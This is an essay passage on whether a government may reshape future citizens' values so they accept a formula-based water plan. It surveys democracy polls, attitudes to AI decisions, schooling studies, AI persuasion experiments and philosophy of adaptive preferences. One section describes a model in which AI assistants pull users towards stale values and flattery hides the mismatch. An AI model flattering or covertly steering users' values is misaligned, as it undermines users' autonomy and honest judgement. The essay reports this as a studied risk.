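Democracy is a way of making decisions, so surveys about it resemble the water plan more than any of these games do. In 2016 the political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued that citizens of long-established democracies, especially young people, were becoming less attached to democratic government. They used a survey question that asks people to rate how essential it is to live in a democracy, from 1 to 10. Among Americans born before the Second World War, 72% chose 10, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980.

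Their article provoked an unusually fierce dispute. The *Journal of Democracy*, which had published it, posted three critiques online, by Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel, by Pippa Norris, and by Voeten (2018), and a reply from Foa and Mounk. Several of the critics thought the evidence was selective.

The figures count only people who gave the highest answer. If every older person answered 10 and every younger person answered 9, the share choosing 10 would drop from 100% to zero, though both groups would consider democracy very important. A single survey also cannot show whether young adults will become more attached to democracy as they age.

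Polls repeated over time are more informative. The Monkey Cage's *No, people really aren't turning away from democracy* (2016) tracked how people in Western countries rated four systems of government over two decades. In most of these countries, more than 90% called democracy a fairly or very good system. Government by experts came second everywhere, some way behind, and army rule had almost no support. Support for democracy rose a little in some countries, but there was no general trend.

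Foa and Mounk's supporters can answer that almost everyone praises democracy when an interviewer asks about it, so approval is a weak test of commitment. Asking about the alternatives too is more revealing. In the European Values Study, people rate a democratic system and three alternatives: a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections, decisions by experts instead of the government, and rule by the army.

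The study's data for eighteen European democracies, which run to about 2018, offer little support for Foa and Mounk's claims about democracy itself. With age and generation held constant, approval of democracy rose in nearly all of these countries over the preceding decade. Generations differed modestly, and in Spain and the Netherlands the youngest adults were more supportive than earlier generations. Modernisation theorists expect people raised in security to demand more of a say, so they would have predicted a clearer rise from one generation to the next.

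The answers about alternatives are more mixed:

| Alternative | Where support has grown or is higher among the young | Where support has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| A strong leader without parliament or elections | Grew in Italy, Slovakia and Spain | The Netherlands, Norway and Poland |
| Experts instead of the government | Higher among the young in Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom | Germany, Lithuania, Poland and Switzerland |
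| The army | Grew in France, Norway, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, especially among the young | No general pattern |

Italy had one of the clearest shifts, with average support for a strong leader rising from 0.21 in 2008 to 0.32 in 2018 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Norway and Sweden, people who came of age in the 1960s and 1970s were the most opposed to such a leader, while both their elders and the youngest adults were more open to one. As older people die and young ones with similar views replace them, the average there may barely change.

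The question about experts is the survey question closest to the water plan, because it describes people deciding what is best for the country without answering to voters. The figures show no common European trend in support for this. The young people in Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom who are more willing to accept it mostly approve of democracy too. A resident could likewise support democracy in general and be content to leave water to a formula.

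So the general commitment to democracy appears to have held, while some people have come to think it rules out less. But people may also keep the word "democracy" and change what they mean by it. In the four countries where support for the army grew, more young people also came to think that a military takeover can be a legitimate part of democracy if the government is incompetent. When respondents like these say they approve of democracy, their answers are not good evidence that they want a say in government. In principle, approval could stay at 90% for a century while people stopped caring about having a say.

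In *The democracy falling narrative*, Brunkert, Puranen and colleagues (2025) tested the common idea that right-wing populist parties have succeeded because poorer and less educated Europeans have turned against democracy and its liberal principles. They divided the electorates of most European Union countries into five classes by income and education, and compared surveys from the mid to late 1990s with surveys from the late 2010s or early 2020s. They found no evidence that such a shift explains the parties' rise.

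In Germany, average trust in parliament, the government and political parties rose from about 0.30 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did so in every class. Among supporters of the populist party Alternative for Germany, it was only about 0.20. In Poland, average trust fell from nearly 0.40 to just above 0.20, but supporters of the populist Law and Justice party, which was then in power, trusted these institutions much more than other voters did. Trust in institutions thus depends partly on whether one's own side is running them, so it is a poor measure of how much people value a process.

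The study is only indirect evidence about the young, because it compares social classes rather than birth cohorts. Welzel, who co-wrote it, had already taken a side in the dispute with Foa and Mounk. Still, Brunkert and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as researchers who compared generations. The study's surveys end in the early 2020s, so the new rounds of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study will be the next test of whether support has held up.

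### Human and automated decision-makers

In the water plan, a formula replaces human judgement altogether, and until recently few surveys asked how people feel about that. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked two representative samples of Swiss adults the same questions, 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022.

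Respondents considered seven decisions that an AI system could make: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each one, they said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide, and then what the best way to make the decision would be. The table gives their answers to the second question, averaged over all seven decisions.

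| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI decides, and a human checks and can intervene | 30% | 26% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| A human alone | 18% | 26% |
| Don't know | 2% | 1% |

The share who wanted no AI involvement rose by almost half in eighteen months. Most of the change came from fewer people choosing an AI decision with a human check. The share who found an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%.

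Respondents' views depended heavily on the type of decision. By 2023 about 40% wanted only humans to decide on matters like releasing prisoners or ending therapy, and only about 3% thought an AI system should decide on ending therapy without human oversight. They were much less concerned about insurance premiums, though demand for human control increased there too. A water formula is perhaps more like an insurance premium than a parole decision, since it applies a rule to records of use. In a severe drought, when someone has to go without, it might seem more like a medical decision.

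These answers suggest that people's preference for having a person involved is stable, but their view of how much that person should do is less so. In both surveys, more than 80% of respondents wanted a human to make the decision or at least check it, and the most popular choice was a human decision with advice from AI. The number who thought the human should work without AI changed between the surveys.

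It is less clear that the underlying concern is about process. Someone might reject an AI diagnosis because she wants a doctor to listen to her, which is a preference about process. Or she might think AI makes more mistakes, in which case better results would remove her objection. The survey question did not specify good results, as the water example did, so the answers cannot be used to separate these reasons.

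In Switzerland as a whole, acceptance of decisions by AI had fallen by mid-2023, even though 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, including 15% who used it regularly. This is contrary to what supporters of automation often expect, which is that people will accept it once they have used it. But the surveys interviewed different people, and only the 2023 survey asked about ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether those who used it became more or less willing to let AI decide.

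News coverage is another possible cause. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, so people who never used it could have read a lot about its risks. The change in acceptance also differed between groups. People with university degrees kept roughly the same views, while those with less education became more critical. Women became less accepting in five of the seven cases, and men in only one. To judge whether direct experience was the main influence, we would need to know how much each group had used AI, and for what.

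Using a chatbot is also different from living under an automated decision. Asking ChatGPT for recipes does not teach a person what it is like to have a machine refuse her a loan. A better test would follow people from before a machine starts deciding their loans, benefits or water bills until years afterward. It would also record how good the decisions were, since people might come to accept the machine only because it rarely made mistakes.

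## How far values can be changed on purpose

The government behind the water plan might try to influence what people value in 2126. It could teach every child for four generations that a fixed formula is the natural way to share water. Whether that would work is a separate question from whether it would be wrong. Governments have often tried to shape values through schools, and in a few cases researchers have been able to isolate the effect of the schooling.

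### A new politics textbook in China

The clearest case is a Chinese reform of senior high schools. The education ministry wrote in 2001 that schools should give students "a correct worldview" and correct values. Nearly every province introduced new politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, but in different years. Students who started high school in the year of the change used the new books throughout, while those who had started a year earlier used only the old ones.

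Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timing in *Curriculum and Ideology* to measure the books' effect. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces and compared year groups within each province. Suppose trust in officials was five points higher among students with the new books than among those a year older. If trust was only two points higher in the younger group in provinces that had not changed their books, the effect of the new books would be three points.

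Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unrestrained democracy. These shifts were about 10–20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people without the intended view who adopt it because of the books. The median rate was 8%, at the top of the 3–8% range that earlier research found for the American channel Fox News. If 70% of residents would otherwise object to the water plan, an 8% rate would reduce that to about 64%.

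The oldest students had left school about four years before the survey, and the books had affected them about as much as they had affected the youngest. The students do not seem to have been repeating exam answers, because their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, and the results were similar for science students, for whom the politics exam mattered less.

Other parts of the reform failed. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but they came to care slightly less, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as an obstacle to economic growth. The books had no clear effect on national identity or political participation.

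The findings about democracy are the most relevant to the water plan, but some are less secure than others. When the researchers gave a paper version of the survey to 347 students who had ignored the online one, the results for trust in officials and for markets were similar, but the result for confidence in the political wisdom of ordinary people was quite different. The government was teaching a specific conception of democracy, under which China was already democratic, rather than teaching students that having a say is unimportant. The word "election" appeared 120 times in the new textbook, compared with twice in the old one.

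### Effects that outlast a regime

Four years is a short time compared with the century before 2126. In *Children of the State*, Lindskog and Carelli (2024) looked for effects that last much longer. They studied 19 reforms that extended compulsory schooling in 15 European countries during the twentieth century, 13 under democratic school systems and 6 under authoritarian ones. They compared people born just too early for each reform with people born just late enough, using surveys from around 2018 to 2020, decades after most of them had left school.

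The survey measured views on strong leadership and obedience as principles of government, so the answers come close to a process preference. On a five-point scale, opposition to this kind of rule was 0.13 points higher among people affected by the democratic reforms. Under authoritarian systems it was 0.09 points lower, but that difference was not statistically different from zero and came from a comparison of only 2,542 people. The study therefore provides stronger evidence for a lasting effect of schooling in a democracy than for one of schooling under authoritarian rule.

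German reunification in 1990 tested what happens to people's values when a regime ends. East Germans left a communist state and joined West Germany, with its market economy and elected parliament. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that East Germans still wanted a bigger role for the state in supporting people than West Germans did, and that the difference was greatest among older people. They estimated that the difference would take one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years, to disappear.

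That estimate now looks too short. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that the state should be mainly responsible for the financial security of groups such as the sick and the old. By 2017 the gap had narrowed by 4 to 12 points, depending on the group, mostly in the first five years. After 2002 it narrowed mainly because younger people replaced older ones, as one would expect if adults have settled dispositions. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, the gap over support for the sick would take another 98 years to close. Even people born after reunification favoured state support more if their parents had lived in the East.

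It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the research, quotes two possible explanations. East German schools taught the virtues of communism, but people may also have got used to a state that did a great deal. If habit was the main cause, the government behind the water plan might not need to teach the formula in schools, because living under it for forty years could have the same effect.

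### Preschool and ideas of fairness

Experiments with young children can establish causes more firmly, because researchers can choose at random who receives an education. In *The Effect of Early-Childhood Education on Social Preferences*, Cappelen, List and colleagues (2020) followed children randomly assigned at age 3 or 4 to full-time preschool, a parenting programme or neither. At ages 6 to 8, the children chose how to divide real rewards. Those who had attended preschool had become more egalitarian in their view of fairness. The parenting programme led children to give more weight to the total amount handed out, relative to fairness.

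The longest follow-up comes from the Abecedarian Project, which enrolled babies from poor families in North Carolina between 1972 and 1977. All the families received nutritional, medical and social support, and a randomly chosen half of the children also received full-day education until they were five. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018) had 78 of the project's children, by then aged 39 to 45, play the ultimatum game, in which they responded to repeated offers of a share of $20.

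Both groups often refused offers of less than half, but they differed when an offer gave them more than half. Adults who had received the early education rejected 43% of these offers, at a cost to themselves, compared with 4.5% in the control group. These figures come from only about half of the 78 participants, because the researchers gave the others hardly any offers above $10.

The Abecedarian teachers were trying to develop children's language, thinking and emotional control, and the children's refusal of generous offers forty years later was an unintended effect. The preschool and parenting programmes in the other experiment moved children's choices in different directions. Education can evidently change what people consider a fair share, but a government that wanted to instil one particular view would need to know which kind of education produces it. Neither experiment tested whether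 the children came to care more or less about how decisions are made.

### Schooling that works against the state

More schooling can also make people doubt what their government tells them. In 1986 China extended compulsory education to nine years, mainly to develop a skilled workforce. Officials at the time were justifying growing inequality as necessary for national prosperity. De Vera, Garcia-Brazales and Lin (2026), in *Educating for Growth, Breeding Skepticism*, compared people just young enough to be covered by the law with people just too old. Each extra year of school reduced agreement that prosperity requires a wider income gap by 7% of a standard deviation, and increased concern about government corruption by 5%.

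De Vera and colleagues think this happened partly because education led people into better jobs, where they found that talent and effort could advance them only to a certain point. Their children had similar doubts. The textbook study found that new content increased trust in officials. Together, the two studies suggest that a state can influence pupils through what it teaches and still lose some of that influence through what they experience as adults. Residents of 2126 who learned at school that the water formula was impartial might change their minds if they noticed that some districts always did better.

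Families can also resist what schools teach. In *Resisting Education*, the economist Carvalho and his co-authors model parents who counter a school's message at home and communities that campaign to change the curriculum or set up their own schools. In this model, a government may be unable to eliminate the views it dislikes, and pushing too hard can cause a backlash that spreads them. Cantoni and colleagues cite research on a real case, in which early twentieth-century US policies meant to assimilate German-Americans backfired. Lindskog and Carelli also found that among the least educated Europeans, those who had grown up with an authoritarian curriculum were less favourable to autocratic leadership than those who had not. They connect this with studies in which repression turned people against a regime.

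### Persuasion by conversational AI

An AI chatbot can answer each person's objections individually and at any hour, whereas a school gives every pupil in a class much the same lesson. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises some of the earlier evidence that this persuades people. In a 2025 experiment, the language model GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic information about the person it was talking to. In 2024, researchers found that short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

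Most effects fade much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, and skilled human persuaders moved them by 7.3. At a later follow-up, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, with 2,888 people, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on whether people chose to donate again.

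*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a more lasting effect on moral questions. About 50 people rated moral cases before and after talking to a chatbot that tried to shift their judgements, and they also talked to a neutral chatbot for comparison. On an index of proportional change, the persuasive chatbot scored 0.107 higher than the neutral one straight after the conversation and 0.128 higher two weeks later. The sample is very small, the later result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers removed two outliers. Despite the title, the experiment measured judgements of particular cases, and people can change many of those without changing what they value.

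A single conversation is also a poor model of using an assistant every day for years. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset on persuasive conversations, comes a little closer because each participant discussed the same topic with an AI system over four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and false health information, so the data do not show whether repeated conversations could change how people think decisions should be made.

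### How assistants could hold values in place

Persuasion is not the only way AI could affect values. An assistant that learns what its user cares about, and then advises her accordingly, could make her slower to change even if nobody intended this. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of the possibility. It uses three quantities for each person:

- *V*, the person's present values
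- *M*, the assistant's record of those values
- *E*, the values that would serve the person best in present circumstances

At each step the assistant updates its record:

new *M* = (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*

The person's values then respond both to the assistant and to experience:

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

Here *λ* is how quickly the assistant learns, *α* is how strongly it pulls its user towards its record of her, and *w* is how quickly she learns from experience. The full model adds small random changes and the influence of friends.

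Suppose a drought leads a woman to care more about who controls the water. Her assistant's record of her dates mostly from before the drought, so the assistant keeps choosing news and suggesting arguments that suit her earlier views, which pulls her back towards them.

If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, people eventually follow at a fixed distance. The assistant's record is then *v*/*λ* behind its user, so at each step it pulls her back by *αv*/*λ*. To keep up, she has to learn enough from experience to make up for that pull as well as for the new change, *v*. Her distance from the values that would suit her circumstances is therefore

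(*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

The table shows how many steps behind she would be if *w* is 0.05, the value used in most of the simulations.

| Assistant's pull (*α*) | Assistant's learning speed (*λ*) | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

An influential assistant that learns slowly makes its user's values lag behind her circumstances six times as long as they would without one. But her values still change, and if circumstances stopped changing, the assistant would catch up with her and its pull on her values would disappear. This delay is much weaker than value lock-in, where one set of values stays protected against change for a very long time.

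The model comes closer to lock-in when institutions respond to what people value. When people's values change more slowly, laws and customs do too, which gives people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, a society without assistants changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With the assistant in the table that causes the most delay, it changes at a seventh of that speed.

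Users may not notice the problem. In the model, people trust an assistant when its record matches their values, so someone with outdated values will keep using an assistant that shares them. An assistant that flatters its user can hide even a real mismatch. Tomašev and colleagues propose that assistants should reduce their influence and learn faster when a user's values no longer suit her circumstances. In their simulations, this lets people move away from their old values after a sudden change.

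But to do this, an assistant would need some measure of which values suit the times, and whoever supplied that measure could steer the assistant's users. If contentment with the formula made life easier in 2126, then in the model a resident who still wanted a say would count as badly adapted, and an assistant that helped her keep that wish would count as part of the problem. The researchers say they are not making ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. They used no data from real people, so the model shows how assistants could slow changes in values, not that they do.

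### Opinions, conceptions and the concern itself

A government could reduce objections to the water plan by changing residents' opinions on a specific question, such as whether the formula prevents shortages. It could also change which procedures they consider fair, so that they see an impartial formula as fairer than a vote. Or it could try to make them stop caring who decides or how.

Researchers have shown repeatedly that people can change others' specific opinions, although the effect of one conversation usually fades. Some evidence suggests that schooling can change which procedures people accept. Chinese students came to see their political system as more democratic, and longer schooling in European democracies made people less willing to accept a strong leader. The preschool experiments are weaker evidence for this because they measured ideas of a fair share rather than views on procedures.

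None of these studies shows that anyone can remove a population's concern for process. De Vera and colleagues cite research suggesting that the concern persists even in authoritarian countries, where people often tolerate unequal incomes but resent corruption and unfair procedures. Removal may still be possible, because no researcher has tried it and no government has had a century to try it with modern schooling and AI.

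But the government may not need to go that far. If residents learned to see the formula as a fair process, they could accept the plan and still care about fair process as much as people do today.

### Forecasting the choices of the powerful

Small effects could add up over a century. Suppose 70% of people object to the plan now, each generation starts with its parents' views, and schools then persuade 8% of the remaining objectors. After four generations, about 50% would object. More than a quarter of the measures in the textbook study showed persuasion rates above 20%. At a rate of 20%, about 29% would object after four generations. If schools taught children to expect a say, opposition could grow instead.

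Predicting what people will value in 2126 therefore partly requires predicting what governments will choose to teach and whether parents will let them. Future values may also depend on AI companies, whose decisions about how quickly an assistant updates its picture of a user could affect how quickly millions of people change their minds. We can learn little about any of these choices by surveying today's public. Nor can a government bind its successors. China began one curriculum reform in 1992 and the next in 2001. At that rate, a region's children would go through about eleven curricula in a century, and people not yet born would write most of them.

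## Whether it is wrong to change people's values so that they stop objecting

Suppose that, besides fixing the formula in the water plan, the government arranges that nobody in 2126 will mind it. For four generations, schools teach that a formula is the natural way to share water, and doctors treat the few people who still resent it. A poll in 2126 finds that 97% of residents are content, and officials announce that they have dealt with the objection of 2026.

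Researchers have measured much weaker effects from schooling and persuasion than this, but suppose the programme works. Officials would have answered the objection if they had changed the plan or given people good reason to think they were mistaken. If they had left the plan alone and removed people's tendency to object, they would only have silenced it. The poll results would look the same in both cases, so they cannot show which one happened.

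Silencing an objection in this way is also not obviously wrong, since no resident feels wronged. Philosophers have given several reasons for thinking it is wrong, and some apply to many cases besides the water plan.

### Approval produced by the plan

Officials cannot justify the plan by pointing to the poll, because the plan itself produced the approval. If they could, they could justify any policy, even one that gave half the water to the mayor's relatives, as long as it came with schooling effective enough to make people approve of it.

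Utilitarians commonly judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, the political theorist Jon Elster asked why policies should be judged this way when the process that took an option away may also have shaped what people want.

Schooling can remove the poll's value as evidence that the formula is fair. Suppose an outsider thinks the formula is as likely to be unfair as fair. If residents judged for themselves, there might be a 90% chance that most would approve of a fair formula and a 30% chance that most would approve of an unfair one. On learning that most do approve, she should raise her estimate that the formula is fair from 50% to 75%. But if schooling makes majority approval 97% likely in either case, her estimate should stay at 50%.

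Her estimate does not fall, either, because the circularity argument removes one piece of evidence for the plan without providing any against it. The argument also doesn't show that every act that produces its own approval is wrong. A girl who learns to read will probably be glad that she did, partly because of the lessons themselves. Her parents don't need her later approval to justify sending her to school, because reading is useful to her in other ways.

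A utilitarian could add that contentment is a benefit wherever it comes from. Residents who are happy with the formula are better off, at least in that respect, than residents who resent it. A critic who rejects this defence has to explain what is wrong with the contentment itself.

### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Elster's *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them. Elster objected that the fox thinks them sour only because he expects to go without them. He called preferences formed this way adaptive and considered them a poor basis for deciding who should get the grapes.

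Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, gives the harsher example of a poor, overworked and sick man who may be satisfied with his life because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught him to be. Sen says nobody would think this man is doing well. People with little hope learn to want only what they can get, and their lack of desire for more may come from fear of disappointment, so it does not show what they would value "on serious and fearless reflection". Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, similarly holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

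Sen also points out that a person can still value something she has learned to be happy without. The poll in 2126 measures only whether residents are content. Many of them might still want a say if they could have one without risking their supply.

But the people in Sen's examples lack food, health or rest, while the residents of 2126 lack only a say in decisions. Sen would judge their lives by what they are able to do and be, and people disagree about whether taking part in decisions belongs on that list. He credits Adam Smith with observing that what people need to appear in public without shame depends on local custom. By that reasoning, having no vote may be humiliating only in a town where the neighbours vote.

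A critic also cannot escape the problem simply by giving up satisfaction as the measure of a good life. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that even Sen's approach sometimes relies on asking people what they want. If the residents have learned not to want a say and they help draw up the list of things that matter, they will leave having a say off the list.

Other philosophers have defended adapted preferences. In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we can tell which ones by asking how the person herself appraises them. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love singing has adapted to her options, and there is nothing wrong with her new love. By this standard, residents who thought about their acceptance of the formula and endorsed it would have a reasonable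 preference. But thorough enough schooling could also shape how they appraise it.

The philosopher Serene Khader, who writes about poor women in developing countries, worries about disrespect. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that do not promote flourishing, and the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. The definition does not imply that the person is irrational or that her preferences are not her own.

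Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make when they look for such preferences, and a visitor to the region in 2126 could make all of them. First, he might assume that silent residents are content when they are only making the best of a system they cannot change. Second, he might mistake a trade-off for indifference. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection from her husband because she could lose his income and her physical safety if she refused him. A resident might likewise keep quiet because she fears that complaints would disrupt the supply. Third, he might assume that residents are deprived because their way of life is unfamiliar to him, when they are flourishing without votes.

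Her warning also applies to today's critics of the plan. If they call a whole region's contentment worthless because of how its people grew up, they treat those people as incapable of judging their own lives. But the reviewer finds a flaw in Khader's case against calling such preferences non-autonomous. Khader concludes that the description is false because it would be disrespectful or unhelpful to tell people it applies to them, but an outsider's judgement can be tactless and still correct.

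Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, offers a way to distinguish the runner from the fox. He calls an influence covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she is unaware of it. In one of his examples, a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, and people leave their seats wanting ice-cream and thinking they want it because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, they either find their own reasons for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. The fox's preference also has a covert explanation, because he could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew why he thought so. The runner's preference does not, since she knows exactly why she took up singing.

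A resident could try this test on herself by reading the government's files from 2026. If she learned that officials had designed her lessons to prevent complaints and still found the case for the formula convincing, her acceptance would be her own by Colburn's standard. If she no longer found it convincing, the government would have silenced her. On this account, the fault lies in how the government influenced her, even if the formula is perfectly fair.

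### Power over people who come later

C. S. Lewis worried more about the people who shape others' values than about the contented people who result. In his lectures *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. He thought that a generation able to shape its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker, whatever machines it left them, because it would already have decided how they would use those machines.

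Lewis knew that teachers had always shaped their pupils. He thought teachers of the past differed from the planners he feared, whom he called Conditioners, because those teachers were subject to the same moral standards they taught. He compared them to old birds teaching young birds to fly. The Conditioners stand outside all such standards and choose which ones to produce in others.

In the water plan, officials who sincerely believe that an impartial formula is the fairest way to share water, and who teach that to their own children, are doing what teachers have always done. They would be much closer to Lewis's Conditioners if they thought the objection was sound but trained people out of it because it was inconvenient, especially if they sent their own children to schools that teach the value of a vote.

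Lewis then argued that the Conditioners would have no basis for choosing. They could not appeal to duty, because they would have to decide whether people should go on believing in it, so they would be left with their own impulses. This argument is persuasive about planners who revise every value at once, but the water officials want to alter only one. They can judge the change by other values they still hold, such as health and peace between neighbours. People revise their values this way all the time.

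His argument also assumes that the planners succeed. He observed that earlier educational schemes had achieved little, and he was grateful for the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children. In his account, each generation has power over the next but also limits the power of its predecessors by rebelling against them. He feared an age that could prevent the rebellion. A fixed formula removes residents' means of changing the arrangement and the schooling removes their motive, so by his standard the two together are considerably worse than either alone.

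The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a related argument against parents choosing genetic enhancements for their children in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). A teenager can partly free herself from the way her parents raised her by criticising it, but she cannot do the same with a genetic decision they made before she was born. Habermas thought this could prevent her from seeing herself as the sole author of her life and as her parents' equal.

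His argument supports stricter standards for drugs and genetic changes than for teaching. Critics can reply that nobody chooses their genes, but part of his point is that a person whose traits come from chance has not had anyone else's intentions built into her. A stronger reply is that the effects of early upbringing are also hard to undo. This suggests that what matters is whether people can later question an influence, biological or not.

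Habermas allowed genetic treatment for serious disease because doctors can presume that the patient would later agree to it. The water officials can't presume agreement just because they know that treated residents will be pleased, since the treatment itself would cause that agreement. They would have to show that people would agree to the treatment if nobody had treated them.

### Losing something that nobody misses

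In the early 1970s Los Angeles County built a drainage channel that left only 11 to 18 inches of soil along the middle of a major boulevard, too little for real trees. Officials installed more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs instead. Vandals tore some of them down, and the county stopped planting more.

The planner Martin Krieger used such cases in "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?", a 1973 article in *Science*. He argued that people learn to want rare natural places, as they learn to want other things that advertisers promote, and that public policy could therefore teach them to want environments that are cheap to provide. He thought plastic trees could do much more to "give most people the feeling that they are experiencing nature".

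The philosopher Mark Sagoff conceded to defenders of this view that wealth, comfort and even ecology give no reason to reject plastic trees. He also thought it was no use objecting that each natural place is unique, because everything is unique if described in enough detail. For the same reason, someone defending people's right to a say cannot rely on the claim that this right is unique.

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied to Krieger in 1974, and revised the reply as *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*. He accepted that careful analysts can include almost any value in their calculations, even beauty or procedural fairness, but objected that they treat every value as somebody's want. If education changed people's wants so that real trees satisfied none of them better than plastic trees did, the analysis would favour plastic trees. Tribe thought most people would sense that this analysis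 left something out.

Tribe identified two losses. One is the freedom to choose what to want, which he thought people can exercise only by reference to principles they regard as binding on them. The other is the sense of obligation. Tribe imagines someone who feels it would be wrong to strip-mine a wilderness. To be heard in court or in a planning office, she has to argue that campers would lose a place they enjoy. Tribe feared that arguing this way would, over time, erode the feeling of obligation that made her speak up.

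Supporters of public hearings may also rest their case on what people want. If they defend a water council because people like having a say, their argument no longer holds once people stop liking it. Supporters who believe that officials owe people a hearing should say so, because people can be owed something they don't want.

However, Tribe's argument works less well for a say in decisions than for a forest. He wanted the law to recognise that nature "exists for itself", and a forest does go on existing when nobody cares about it. A say in decisions does not exist apart from people, so losing it has to be a loss to someone. The residents may be worse off without it, just as a woman who grew up without music and has never missed it is arguably worse off than she could have been. Many people would agree, but they would hardly call her loss a grave injury, and they would probably not think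 such a loss outweighed a century of clean water.

### The case for changing values

None of these arguments can show that it is always wrong to shape people's values, because everyone who raises a child does it. In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems affect what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that many institutions do it openly. Schools try to develop fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. They add that a system that structures how people interact is never neutral, since it makes some actions easier and others harder. Residents who vote on water come to expect a vote, for example, while those whose region uses a formula get used to not having one.

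Some changes in values are clearly improvements. Swiss men's views on women's suffrage were better in 1971 than in 1959. Anyone who helped change those views did something good, even though many of the men who voted no would have resented the attempt.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published the reversal test, a way to check whether people oppose a change only because they are used to things as they are. It applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that both lowering it and raising it would be bad should explain why the present level is the best one. If she cannot, she may be biased towards the status quo.

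The test is awkward for the plan's critics when it is applied to concern for fair process. Imagine people who cared about process ten times as much as people do now. They might refuse emergency repairs, such as fixing a burst pipe, until everyone had spoken at a hearing. Most critics would not want that, so they have to explain why people's current level of concern is the right one.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several explanations that could justify keeping the present level. It might be an evolutionary adaptation, but evolution would have fitted this concern to small groups rather than to regions of several million people. The transition can also do harm, for example because courts and councils depend on people caring about procedure, but the harm would be small if the change took a century. Some people also value their present character, which is a reason not to alter them but barely applies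 to people who do not yet exist.

The last explanation, risk, is the most convincing. People who stopped caring about process altogether would have no motive to start again, even if officials began to cheat them. That mistake would be much harder to correct than caring too much, because people who cared too much could notice the delays and decide to care less. This is a reason to be wary of removing the concern, but hardly a reason against reducing it slightly.

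Bostrom and Ord also proposed a double reversal test. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, so doctors give people a lasting treatment that cancels the effect. Later the chemical disappears, and people will become more intelligent than before unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would think it right to intervene, which suggests that the original level of intelligence was not ideal.

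Something similar could happen with people's concern for fair process. Suppose years of scandal threaten to make people cynical about hearings, so schools teach why hearings matter. When the scandals end, people care somewhat more about hearings than they did at the start. If nobody would want to undo this change, their concern was probably too weak before. The test can therefore count against the government too, since it requires a reason for preferring any level of concern, and the government has offered none for preferring zero except its own convenience.

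### Living people and people not yet born

In 2026, a programme to stop people objecting by changing their values would have to work on adults who already want a say. Changing them without their agreement would override their values and their own judgement about how to live. On most views, this would be wrong even if they ended up happier.

A child born in 2100 has no settled view about water, so there is nothing to override. Her teachers can still wrong her by leaving her unable to form one later, for instance by keeping all criticism of the formula out of the classroom. This is more like failing to give her something she is due than taking something from her.

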